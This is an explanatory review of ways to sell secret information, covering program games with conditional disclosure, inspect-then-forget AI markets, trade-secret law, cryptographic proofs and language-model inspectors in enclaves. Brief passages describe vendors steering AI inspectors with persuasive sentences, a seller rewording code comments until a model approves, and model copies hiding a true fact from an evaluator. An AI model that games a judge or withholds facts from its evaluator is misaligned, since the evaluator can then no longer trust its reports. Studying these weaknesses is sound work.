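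An inventor is in a similar position when he can't prove his method works without showing how it works. But if Country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would do so unconditionally, and Country 1 would read silence as weakness. Economists call this unravelling. The longer workshop version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), points out that conditional disclosure would then be unnecessary in this example. An inspector that reports only "strong" or "weak" would therefore solve the countries' problem, provided Country 2 trusted it to report nothing else.

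The same version includes a case in which being able to disclose isn't enough. Two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each knows only its own valuation, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, neither reveals its valuation, and each bids half the square of it. If the valuations are 0.8 and 0.6, the bids are 0.32 and 0.18, and the firms' combined gain is 0.3. With conditional commitments, both could reveal their valuations and agree that the firm with the higher one will bid a token amount and the other nothing, which would raise their combined gain to almost 0.8.

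### What the folk theorem promises

In game theory, folk theorems show that a wide range of outcomes can be stable if players can punish anyone who departs from them. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem has two conditions.

- **Feasibility.** Some joint plan gives the players these expected payoffs. The plan may depend on everyone's private information and on a random signal that they all see.
- **Interim individual rationality.** For each player, the others have a punishment that holds him to no more than the plan gives him, whatever his private information is. The punishers may know one another's secrets, but he doesn't know theirs.

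The theorem is that payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if they meet both conditions. In the proof, each player submits a device that checks everyone else's. If all the devices are the agreed ones, they disclose everything to one another and follow the plan. If one player submits something different, the other devices disclose nothing to him, share their information among themselves and punish him.

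An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that nobody could gain by lying about their private information. The example above would not meet this requirement, since a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.6 instead of 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because in their model a player can withhold information but can't falsify it.

They say the equilibria include every efficient outcome, meaning every outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This slightly overstates the result, because an efficient outcome must still meet the condition about punishment. For example, giving the whole territory to Country 1 would be efficient, but a strong Country 2 might well prefer to fight.

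The theorem also doesn't single out one equilibrium for the players to choose. Under the deal in the table, which gives 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one, Country 1's expected payoff is 0.7 before it learns Country 2's strength. That is less than the 0.75 it would expect from gambling on a low offer without these devices. The deal is still an equilibrium because Country 2 can threaten to fight whether it is strong or weak, which would leave Country 1 with 0.6. Another equilibrium gives 0.5 to a strong Country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one, which raises Country 1's expected payoff to 0.8. The countries might each commit to the deal they prefer and end up at war.

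DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on program equilibrium has concentrated on finding equilibria and neglected failures to coordinate on one. Bad equilibria also survive. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) models programs that can see only part of each other's code, and proves that every equilibrium in fixed actions of the original game remains an equilibrium, however much the programs see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium even if each can read all of the other's code.

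### How programs could carry it out

A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is too strict, because it would not cooperate with a program that differs only in a code comment. A better rule would depend on what the other program will do, but if each program waits for the other's result, neither ever finishes.

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The opponent may be simulating the program in turn, but eventually one of the simulated copies cooperates outright, and the answer passes back up the chain. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program uses this method for both disclosure and action. It reveals its information to another player if that player's program would also disclose and would follow the plan. A shared random signal makes the simulated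 copies stop together.

The program is slightly exploitable because it occasionally cooperates unconditionally. A player who deviates can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01, this is about 2 percent of u. A smaller ε lowers this limit but makes the simulations run longer. They are sure to end only when the signal falls below ε at two consecutive levels, which takes about 10,000 levels on average at ε = 0.01. The number of calls between the programs grows exponentially with the number of levels. The construction proves that such programs can exist, but a usable version would need shortcuts.

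Another difficulty is that an agent's source code may itself contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what each agent has committed to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. This 2022 proposal is close to later ones for inspectors in enclaves, but the box deletes its contents in response to an attempted leak, whereas an NDAI agreement deletes the secret whenever the talks fail.

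### Withdrawing information or controlling its release

Schlegel and Sun also apply their idea to war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's forces, and the generals negotiate and then forget what they saw. Country 1 would have an agreed split but no knowledge of the weak point in the other country's forces. Under conditional disclosure, it would still know the weak point, and only its commitment would prevent it from attacking.

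The main advantage of forgetting seems to be that once the buyer's agent has forgotten an invention, there is nothing left to police. A commitment not to misuse information has to cover every possible misuse for as long as the information is valuable. That may be feasible when the only misuse is one attack on one place. But a buyer who has seen an invention would have to commit not to use it, publish it or build on it, and a program would have to recognise a breach, which is difficult even for a court.

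Conditional disclosure is more useful before anyone has seen the secret. It lets a party insist on a fair offer, or on seeing the other side's information, before showing its own. Forgetting alone guarantees neither, and it can't undo what the receiving party did with the information during the inspection. The two methods work well together, since a seller could release the secret only to a program that has committed to forget it unless the buyer pays.

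Both methods demand a lot of the technology. Forgetting has to be observable, so Schlegel and Sun rely on enclaves and on one-time programs, which can run only once. Their formal model assumes that everyone sees the pill work.

Conditional disclosure requires that nobody can disclose something false. Inspectors can count tanks, and a test can show that an algorithm compresses files, but an inventor's account of a chemical process could be wrong or dishonest. Forgetting doesn't solve this problem, because the KGB still has to find out whether the names on the list are real before it decides whether to take the pill.

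The agents must also be able to read each other's commitments and know that these commitments govern what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were this transparent. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, and the two researchers doubted that separately trained agents would understand each other unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code "may be impractical" and that different agents' ways of committing may be incompatible.

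A shared inspector makes this easier because the two firms in the compression example only have to read one program, agreed on beforehand, and can keep their own agents' code private. But they can't work out from the program's code how the language model inside it will judge the algorithm.

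## The case for inspect-then-forget information markets

NDAI agreements and Schlegel and Sun's pill mostly concern two parties bargaining over one valuable secret. An earlier proposal deals with many sellers and many small pieces of information. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, March 2024) describes a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, in which AI agents read whole documents, buy a few and forget the rest. This seems to be the first version of the idea that anyone worked out with language models. The group presented the paper at a conference that October under a new title, *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*.

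*Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback*, a forum post, credits the inspect-then-forget idea to an earlier comment by John Wentworth, who suggested that a buyer could inspect information while on a drug that stops him from forming long-term memories. A reader replied that Robin Hanson had already discussed using emulated human minds for this in his book *The Age of Em*.

### How the Bazaar works

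A person with a question gives a buyer agent the question and a budget. The market then runs as follows.

1. The buyer agent posts the question on a bulletin board, along with the most it may spend.
2. Vendor agents search their own collections and reply with a limited number of quotes. Each quote contains a price, a relevance score and the full text of a passage.
3. The buyer agent removes duplicates, and a small ranking model picks the three passages that best match the question.
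4. A language model reads these three passages and their prices and decides which to buy, if any.
5. The market pays the vendors of the chosen passages and erases the others from the agent's memory.
6. The agent may ask follow-up questions in the same way. It then writes an answer using only what it has bought.

Rahaman and colleagues assume that the Bazaar acts as a regulator that controls the buyer agents and makes them forget. This was easy in the simulation, where the experimenters ran both sides of the market. The design has no enclave, so vendors in a real market would have to trust the operator.

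The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models, most of them published in 2023. For each passage, Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote a question that the passage could answer. After automatic filtering, the researchers picked the best 110 questions by hand. The right purchase for each question was the passage it was written from, which they called the gold passage. They set prices according to how often other researchers had cited the paper's first author, and vendors couldn't change them, so a high price had little to do with how well the passage answered the question.

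### What inspection changed

In the main test of inspection, a model had a question and three passages to choose from, the gold passage and two others on the same subject. The other two cost $10 each in play money, and the price of the gold passage ranged from $0 to $80. Across 30 questions, the researchers compared what each model bought when it could read the passages with what it bought when it saw only the paper and section titles.

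| Change when the model could read the passages (%) | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought only the gold passage | +17.24 | +18.34 | +4.79 |
| Bought the gold passage and others | +1.38 | −13.06 | +3.83 |
| Bought only other passages | −14.75 | −6.65 | −3.45 |
| Bought nothing | −6.90 | +3.63 | −6.71 |

It isn't clear what these are percentages of. If they were percentage points, each model's four changes should add up to zero, because it always does one of the four things, but they don't quite. The general pattern is still informative. GPT-4 mostly stopped buying the wrong passages and bought the right one instead, while Llama 2 mostly stopped buying extra passages alongside the right one. If we add Llama 2's first two rows, it obtained the right passage only about 5 percent more often, much less than the 18 percent in the first row.

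A second experiment measured the quality of the final answers. Llama 2 agents had budgets of $10 to $200 in a market where the average passage cost about $10, and GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better. For the same spending, agents that could inspect passages tended to write better answers, especially when they spent a lot. Without inspection, the answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about $50. GPT-4 seems to have been an acceptable judge, since it agreed with two human judges on a sample of 50 comparisons about as often as they agreed with each other.

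However, the agents that couldn't inspect passages also lacked the ranking model in step 3, so some of the improvement may have come from that ordinary search tool rather than from the language model's judgement.

Both experiments also tested a fairly easy kind of valuation. The model had to recognise that a passage answered a question written from that same passage. It didn't have to judge whether the passage was true, or how much money a true passage was worth. Judging code or an invention is harder and needs separate evidence.

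Rahaman and colleagues also tried to prove that inspection can't make a buyer worse off, but their proof assumes that reading a document never lowers the buyer's opinion of it. That assumption is clearly wrong, since inspection often shows a buyer that something is worthless. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a corrected version, in which a buyer who reasons correctly expects to gain from inspection on average because he can decline what he has seen. The large firm in the compression example would think less of most offers after inspecting them, but it could turn those down and still buy the good ones.

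### Wasteful purchases and the order of the options

The same models made some strange purchases. In one test, Rahaman and colleagues offered each model two rewordings of the same gold passage at the same price, so buying both would waste money. GPT-4 and Llama 2 avoided buying both, but GPT-3.5 needed a special prompt to avoid it reliably. When one version cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes, which could include choosing the more expensive version for no reason. Llama 2 also tended to avoid very cheap passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

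The special prompt asked the model to write a debate between two characters, one who wanted the best possible answer and one who didn't want to waste money. This largely fixed the problem in GPT-3.5 and reduced it somewhat in Llama 2.

The order of the options also mattered. The researchers showed the models three passages for each of ten questions, in all six possible orders. Llama 2 was biased toward the last passage and against the middle one, GPT-3.5 was clearly biased against the first, and GPT-4 was slightly biased against the last.

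These results come from models that developers have long since replaced, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on newer ones. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026), a position paper on shopping agents, notes that existing benchmarks for negotiation and purchasing don't treat information as a good with a price.

Studies of agents that shop for ordinary products suggest that newer models still have the order bias seen in the Bazaar. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row of a product page, although they preferred different columns. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), another simulated market, agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time. The direction of the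 bias still varies between models. When *Advertising to Agents* (2026) offered models two neutral descriptions of software tools, those from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first in 80 to 97 percent of trials, but Claude picked it in 21 percent.

An operator could reduce this bias by showing the inspector the same offers in several orders and following the majority of its choices. Overpaying may be harder to prevent. Allouah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9 percent of the time when the price difference was small. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added a sentence, such as a claim to be a best-seller, to the description of one of two identical products and measured how much more that product could cost before agents stopped preferring it. For six kinds of wording that won at least 95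 percent of choices at equal prices, this premium ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. The models they tested were mostly from the GPT-4o generation. A vendor in an information market could easily add such sentences because it writes the text that the inspector reads.

Ventirozos and Shardlow themselves propose a market that doesn't require forgetting. A buyer's agent pays in small steps for facts it hasn't seen. For a used car, it might pay £0.25 for a summary of the service history, then £1.50 for diagnostic codes and records of past invoices, and put down a £20 deposit on an independent report only if the car still looks good. Each payment risks little, and the agent can stop at any point. This works for information that can be divided into cheap pieces, but the small firm's compression algorithm can't be.

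### A fact that is worth less in context

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that inspection helps but argue that it isn't enough. An inspector who has read a document may still lack other facts needed to value it.

In their example, a buyer has to forecast an event and thinks it has a probability of 0.1. A seller knows two relevant facts. The first alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4, but both together would raise it only to 0.2. The event could be the approval of a new drug, where the first fact is that a trial succeeded and the second is that the trial had very few patients.

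The buyer's payoff is a logarithmic score. If he forecasts a probability x, he gets ln x if the event happens and ln(1 − x) if it doesn't, so a confident forecast pays well if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong. The unit of this score is the nat. Having read the first fact, the buyer believes the probability is 0.4 and expects to gain the following by changing his forecast from 0.1 to 0.4:

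0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31.

If he reads both facts, he expects to gain much less by changing his forecast to 0.2:

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04.

(The paper prints only the gains if the event happens, ln 4 and ln 2. These averages follow from its definition of the value of information after inspection.)

The seller can therefore charge up to 0.31 for the first fact alone but only 0.04 for the two together, so he keeps quiet about the second. Someone who knew both facts would judge a forecast of 0.4 quite differently:

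0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05.

The first fact makes the buyer's forecast slightly worse. If he paid 0.30 for it, he ends up about 0.35 worse off than if he had bought nothing, even though his inspector read the fact and reasoned correctly about it.

The seller hasn't lied here, so checking the first fact wouldn't help. But the example depends on the buyer not knowing that there is a second fact. In the paper's full set of numbers, the second fact could also have been favourable, which would have raised the probability to 0.5 and made the pair worth about 0.51. A seller with that good news would share it, so a buyer who knew the seller had both facts would be suspicious of his silence, as in the unravelling argument about the two countries. The buyer could also ask how many patients were in the trial. The objection is strongest when the inspector doesn't know enough about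 the subject to ask the right question, which is often why someone wants to buy information.

### Inspectors who consult other inspectors

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's solution is the Recursive Inspection Protocol. Before an inspector decides whether to buy a piece of information, it can go back to the market and ask whether it should. Other sellers offer information that bears on the answer, and a second inspector reads their offers and decides which to buy. That inspector can consult a third, and so on down to a depth fixed in advance.

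In the forecasting example, a rival seller might offer the second fact. The second inspector sees that the claim about the trial is misleading and that the first inspector is about to pay 0.30 for it, so it buys the correction at any price up to about 0.3. The first inspector then turns the claim down. The correction's only use was to stop the buyer from buying the claim, but he is still better off for having bought it.

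This requires someone in the market to have the correction and offer it. The protocol doesn't seem to stop the seller of the misleading claim from also selling the correction, charging the buyer to avoid a loss the seller created. Competition from other sellers would limit the price.

Repeating the Bazaar at each level fails if each inspector uses only the information bought to help with its own decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why with an example about food. Someone can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best, rice is somewhat unhealthy and raw legumes are toxic, but he knows none of this. The market offers two facts to help him choose his meal: legumes are toxic, and rice is unhealthy. It also offers a third fact, that boiling removes the toxins, to help the inspector choose between the first two. All three are free.

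With simple repetition, the inspector learns about boiling, but the person choosing the meal does not. The best the inspector can do is tell him only that legumes are toxic, so he eats rice. If he also knew about boiling, he would eat boiled legumes. A fact bought to help with one decision can also matter for another decision further up.

The Recursive Inspection Protocol passes back up the chain everything that the deeper inspectors have bought. Each inspector also considers how its purchases will affect every decision above it, including the final one. Information that nobody buys is forgotten. The deepest inspector decides first and sees every offer, but by the time the person at the top makes the final decision, only the purchases remain. This is why Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh model the protocol as a game of imperfect recall.

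### What "optimal before the fact" means

They prove that the protocol is optimal ex ante. If the buyer has to choose a purchasing method before he knows what sellers will offer, no other method gives him a higher expected payoff after subtracting the prices he pays. The comparison covers only methods that respect the sellers' rights, in the sense that a decision can't use advice that sellers offered for it unless the buyer has paid for that advice.

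The protocol isn't optimal in hindsight. If the facts about food had cost money, the person would have done best to boil the legumes and buy nothing, but he couldn't have known that at the start.

The theorem also assumes that every inspector reasons perfectly about probabilities, whereas real models can change their answers when someone reorders the options. It includes the prices of information but not the cost of running all the inspectors. It takes the offers as given, so it doesn't show whether sellers would raise their prices or hold back different facts once buyers adopted the protocol.

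Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that the protocol suits information that sellers already have and can retrieve cheaply, but not information that they have to produce at great expense for each question, as when people train AI models by rating their answers. For that case they propose a different mechanism, in which copies of a model take turns adding information and a human evaluator rewards each copy at the end according to how much it improved the decision.

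Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that this second mechanism can fail. Suppose a true fact would lead the evaluator to the right choice, but a cheap and misleading reply would reverse that choice, and answering the reply would cost 100. The first copy foresees this and never mentions the true fact. They hope to show that the evaluator's loss can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't proved it. They have also built a working server for the recursive market and suggest using it for fact-checking, product tests or questions and answers, but they report no experiments with it.

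### Relying on the operator

Schlegel and Sun value forgetting itself because it acts as a commitment. In the Bazaar, the gain comes from inspection, and forgetting matters only because vendors wouldn't otherwise let the agents read their documents. Accordingly, Rahaman and colleagues' experiments varied whether an agent could read a passage but never whether it forgot one afterwards. Their vendors were programs that always sent the full text, so the results can't show whether real publishers would trust the market enough to do the same.

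If inspection is what matters, an honest operator can provide most of the benefit without special hardware. An operator would plausibly stay honest with the kind of goods in the Bazaar, because leaking a $10 passage would gain it little and could lose it all its vendors once they found out. The owner of a $4 million algorithm has more reason to worry, because a single dishonest employee of the operator could copy it. That owner may prefer to trust a chip manufacturer instead.

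## The case for relying on law, bargaining power and cryptographic proof

Businesses sell news, weather forecasts and financial data every day, although nobody can own the facts in them. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, takes this as a sign that economists have overstated Arrow's paradox. The paradox holds strictly only if the seller can't describe the information without giving it away, as with a string of random digits or some business ideas. Usually a buyer can know, before he has the information, what question it answers and what the answer would be worth to him.

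In Leppälä's account, a buyer will pay at most the value of the information if true, multiplied by the probability that the seller has it and the probability that he will hand it over honestly. In the compression example, if the small firm's reputation raised the large firm's estimate of the chance that the algorithm is good from one in four to three in four, the large firm would pay up to $3 million instead of $1 million, and the sale could go ahead without an inspection. A start-up with no track record gets little help from reputation.

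Arrow's paradox matters to lawyers because it supports a popular argument for strong patents. Oskar Liivak, a law professor at Cornell, has described Arrow's article as a pillar of the incentive theory of patents, since people take it to rule out a purely market-based solution. The usual case for trade-secret law is similarly that firms would share less without it. But Michael Burstein has suggested that some of this sharing would happen anyway through contracts, as the law professor Camilla Hrdy notes.

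### Threatening to tell a rival

An inventor may be able to get paid even after revealing the secret. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, studied an inventor with little money and an easily copied invention that no law protects. They found that if he reveals it to a firm first and negotiates afterwards, he can still expect a sizable share of its market value. The firm has reason to pay him because he could reveal the invention to its rivals, which would reduce its profit.

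Suppose the large firm has a competitor, and the compression algorithm is worth $4 million to either firm if only that firm has it, but $1.8 million to each if both do. Once the small firm has shown the large firm the algorithm, the competitor would pay up to $1.8 million for it. The competitor could pay out of the savings as they appear, so it wouldn't have to trust the small firm's description. To prevent this sale, the large firm has to offer the small firm at least $1.8 million, payable only while no one else has the algorithm. If it pays $1.8 million, it keeps $2.2 million, more than the $1.8 million it would have if the competitor also got the algorithm.

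The small firm gets more than the $1.5 million it could earn alone, but less than the $2.75 million it would get from an NDAI agreement. The threat is empty if there is no second buyer, or if competition would eliminate both firms' profits, because the competitor would then pay nothing. It also fails if the large firm doesn't care who else has the algorithm, which may well be the case for a tool that stores log files.

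### Showing part of the secret

In *The Sale of Ideas*, Anton and Yao (2002) let the seller show only part of what he knows. Two firms are trying to develop the same product. A firm earns Π if it alone succeeds, and nothing if both do. Each firm has a probability α of succeeding by itself, and the seller's know-how would raise this to θ, which only he knows. He first shows both firms enough of the know-how to raise their chances to r, and they can use this part for free. They then bid for exclusive access to the rest. He also puts up a bond L, which he loses if the winning bidder doesn't earn Π.

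If L is less than αΠ, the seller's best disclosure in equilibrium is

r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ))θ,

and he expects to earn (θ − r)Π.

Suppose Π is $10 million, α is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and L is $1 million. The seller reveals enough to bring both firms to r = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Under the winning contract, he receives about $7.33 million if the buyer succeeds alone and loses his $1 million bond otherwise. The buyer succeeds alone with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36, so the seller expects to earn 0.36 × 7.33 − 0.64 × 1, or about $2 million.

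Suppose a bluffer whose entire know-how is worth only 0.4 shows all of it and pretends to have more. The buyer would then succeed alone with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the same contract would give the bluffer 0.24 × 7.33 − 0.76 × 1, or about $1 million. He could earn the same by revealing only 0.3, the amount that matches what he really knows, so he gains nothing by bluffing.

The size of the bond strongly affects how much the honest seller must reveal and how much he can earn. With a bond of half a million dollars, he would have to reveal 0.5 and could expect only $1 million. With $2 million, he could earn the full $4 million that his know-how adds without revealing anything useful. A founder can post a kind of bond by taking a low salary and stock options. The method therefore suits sellers who have something to lose and know-how that they can show in parts, for instance by demonstrating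 a prototype without its documentation.

### What the law protects, and why buyers won't sign

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it independently, but the inventor has to publish it. Trade-secret law covers much more, including formulas, manufacturing processes, customer lists, product plans and knowledge of what doesn't work (Anton and Yao, *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, 2008). But it doesn't protect against someone who makes the same discovery independently. A confidentiality contract lets the seller sue a buyer who saw the secret and used it without permission, and courts sometimes infer a duty of confidentiality even where nobody signed anything.

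According to Anton and Yao, an independent inventor who approaches Microsoft, IBM, a venture capitalist or even a small toy manufacturer normally signs a waiver that leaves him with only his patents and copyrights. They cite a 1996 survey in which nearly half of 243 corporations required a waiver before they would look at an unsolicited idea.

A buyer may already be working on something similar, and a court would later have to decide who knew what and when, and whether they used it. Suppose one idea in a hundred is worth $4 million to a firm, and each confidentiality contract it signs carries a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million. An idea is then worth $40,000 on average, but signing a contract costs an average of $100,000, so the firm does better to sign none.

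In Anton and Yao's model, a seller with a strong idea gives up the right to sue in order to attract more bidders. A seller with a weak idea does the same, because insisting on a contract would reveal that his idea is weak. The strong seller then has to disclose more to show that his idea is better, with less protection for what he discloses.

Contracts can also fail after both sides have signed. Courts are reluctant to enforce high penalties, and sellers often hold back important details even when they have both a patent and a confidentiality contract. Anton and Yao cite disputes over a game idea and over know-how for making petroleum storage tanks, though individual cases can't show how often buyers cheat. The law may help least with the most valuable inventions. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) found that when legal protection is limited, inventors protect large inventions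 mainly through secrecy.

An inspector could make buyers less afraid of lawsuits. A firm has a good defence against a claim that it copied a secret if its employees never saw the secret and the firm can show that the enclave erased it.

### Proving a claim without showing the secret

Cryptography can do part of the inspector's job, with guarantees that depend mainly on mathematics rather than on trusting a chip manufacturer. Four techniques could help in the compression example.

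A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a prover claims that she can colour a network of dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. In each round, she swaps the colours at random and covers every dot. The verifier picks a line at random, and she uncovers the dots at its two ends so he can check that they differ. Because the colours are swapped every round, he can't piece together the full colouring from the pairs he sees. If she has no valid colouring and there are 20 lines, he has at least a 1 in 20 chance of catching her each round, so her chance of passing 200 rounds is below 1 in 25,000.

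Cryptographers can turn a claim about what a program does into a puzzle of this kind. The small firm would publish a fingerprint of its algorithm and prove that the program with this fingerprint shrinks certain files by the promised amount and restores them exactly. After the sale, the large firm could check that it had received the same program. But the large firm would have to let the small firm see the test files.

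**Fully homomorphic encryption** allows computation on encrypted data. The large firm would encrypt its log files, the small firm would run its algorithm on the encrypted files, and the large firm would decrypt the result. Neither would see the other's secret, but the large firm would still need a proof that the small firm hadn't made up the result.

In **multi-party computation**, the two firms' computers carry out the test together. One common method turns the test into a circuit of simple logical steps, and one firm encrypts every step. The other firm gets the keys that match its own input, without revealing that input, and uses them to run the encrypted circuit. The firms learn the result and nothing more about each other's data.

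**Obfuscation** scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. The small firm could hand over a scrambled program that takes a log file and reports only how much space the algorithm would save. The large firm could then test it on its own computers as often as it liked. Stephenson and colleagues think that indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of the technique, could in principle replace the enclave but remains largely theoretical.

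### The forklift that turns out to be an elephant

Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer who relies on proofs has to know what to ask. Someone who wants a forklift might ask for proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. He gets a valid proof and pays, but the product is an elephant. He hadn't thought to ask about upkeep, and the elephant needs 40 gallons of water a day and "responds poorly to emotional neglect".

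A compression program could likewise pass every test of size and accuracy but take a week to open a file. The large firm could add a time limit to the test, but only if it thought to do so. An inspector that reads the code might notice the problem, but could report it only if the firms had agreed on a broad enough question, such as whether the algorithm is fit for daily use. A warranty would also help, because a seller who had to refund the price would have less reason to sell a product that passes the test but is unfit for use.

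Stephenson and colleagues also point out that the proven fact may itself be the secret. They argue that if the Manhattan Project had merely confirmed that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction, rival programmes could have stopped pursuing approaches that would fail.

They make this objection to proofs, but it also applies to an inspector's verdict. The large firm learns from a "yes" that its files can be shrunk by another 15 percent, and its engineers may now think it worth looking for a method. Even a one-word verdict can be valuable to a competitor. An NDAI agreement reveals less when the talks fail, because the buyer can't be sure whether the invention was bad or the agents disagreed about the price.

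### Dividing the work between models and cryptography

All four techniques require someone to write the question down as an exact calculation. This is easy for "does the program restore every file?" but not for "is this method already public under another name?". *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving less exact questions like the second to a language model.

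The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, call their design a Trusted Capable Model Environment. It works much like the shared inspector in the compression example. The paper's own examples suggest the following division of work:

| Task | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which of two people is richer | Cryptography | The calculation is short and exact |
| Count the customer age groups that two companies share | Cryptography, or a model if there are many attributes | Cryptographic costs grow with the size of the circuit |
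| Find out whether research groups are working on the same question | Model | The groups describe their projects in ordinary language |
| Check whether a business stores passwords safely | Model | Someone has to read and understand the code |

*Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) describes how hard it is to know whether a trade secret deserves protection without first revealing it. The password check is relevant to this problem. One of the paper's examples is potentially biased software that courts use for bail and sentencing. An inspector could check the software for a regulator without publishing it, but a one-word verdict would give a defendant little to challenge in court.

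Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptography's. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check three-colourings of a thousand random networks, and it was right only 35 percent of the time. It accepted 14 percent of the correct colourings, and 83 percent of those it accepted were correct. They call the model relatively precise, but it follows from these figures that about 73 percent of the colourings were correct. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have been almost as precise and more than twice as accurate.

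Newer models would probably do better, but a few lines of ordinary code can check a colouring without mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that models could write such code more often than they could check the colouring themselves. It therefore seems sensible to let the model decide what to test and write the test, and have an ordinary program or a cryptographic protocol carry it out.

Cryptographers have also tried to run language models under encryption. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites several such systems, including Puma, which ran LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model, in five minutes. That may be acceptable for a one-word answer, but an inspector that reads a large program and writes pages of notes would take far longer. The paper also cites 2026 work by Chantasantitam and colleagues on property attestation (vouching that a model has a stated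 property) for large generative models.

If proving what a language model had output took little computation, the small firm would not need an enclave. It could run the agreed inspector on its own machine and prove that this model, given this prompt and the code with the published fingerprint, had answered "yes". The secret would never leave that machine, so nobody would need to erase it. But the small firm could keep rewording the comments in its code until the model said "yes". To prevent this, the firms would have to settle the fingerprint before choosing the prompt.

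### Which tool suits which secret

A patent is usually the better tool for an invention, such as a machine part, that a competitor could work out from the finished product, because the first sale would end the secrecy anyway. Partial disclosure suits know-how that can be split into parts and has several competing buyers. Confidentiality contracts work best between firms that expect to deal with each other again, or where misuse would be easy to detect.

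Cryptographic proof is best for claims that a short, exact test can settle, especially if the secret is so valuable that its owner won't trust any chip. The case for an inspector is strongest when someone has to read and understand the secret to value it, and the seller has neither a reputation nor money for a bond. For the small firm's algorithm, a proof could establish how well it compresses files, and an inspector could read the code for tricks.

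## What erasure adds, and what still gets out

Two rules protect the small firm's code during an inspection. Only a yes or no may leave the enclave, and the program destroys everything else when it finishes. Most of the proposals treat these as a single safeguard, but Shumailov and colleagues separate them. Their design requires both "information flow control", which limits what goes in and out, and "statelessness", which means the model retains nothing between sessions.

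The output limit is what prevents expropriation during the session. If the enclave limited its output to one word but never erased anything, the large firm would get no more of the code than it would with erasure, as long as nobody broke in. If the enclave erased everything but let the inspector write an unrestricted report, the large firm could ask for a report that included the code, and erasing the session afterwards would come too late. Theorem 1 in the NDAI paper only requires that the buyer leave with nothing if the talks fail, so it would hold equally well for an enclave that never erased anything, provided nobody ever broke in.

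Erasure by itself prevents expropriation only when the person or agent that saw the secret keeps working for the buyer. The KGB officers read the list themselves, and a buyer agent in the Information Bazaar reads many passages before it writes its answer. Everything such an agent does later is a kind of output, so the only practical safeguard is to make it forget.

### What erasure protects against

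For an inspector in an enclave, the benefit of erasure comes after the session.

| Event | Does a one-word limit help? | Does erasure help? |
|---|---|---|
| The large firm asks the inspector to print the code | Yes | No |
| The large firm asks many questions in a row | Partly | No |
| Someone breaks into the enclave during the inspection | No | No |
| Someone breaks into it a year later | No | Yes |
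| The operator reuses the session for another client | Only if that client faces the same limit | Yes |
| A court orders the operator to hand over its records | No | Yes, if the erasure came first |
| A competitor of the small firm buys the operator | No | Yes |

A firm that deletes records once it expects a lawsuit may be penalized for destroying evidence, so the two firms should agree on the erasure before the session starts.

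### What the program has to destroy

Besides the context and the cache, the secret may end up in temporary files that the inspector writes when it tests code, or in parts of memory that the operating system moves to disk. Logs, crash reports and backups can hold further copies. Finding and overwriting every copy is unreliable, so engineers usually encrypt everything the program stores and then destroy the key.

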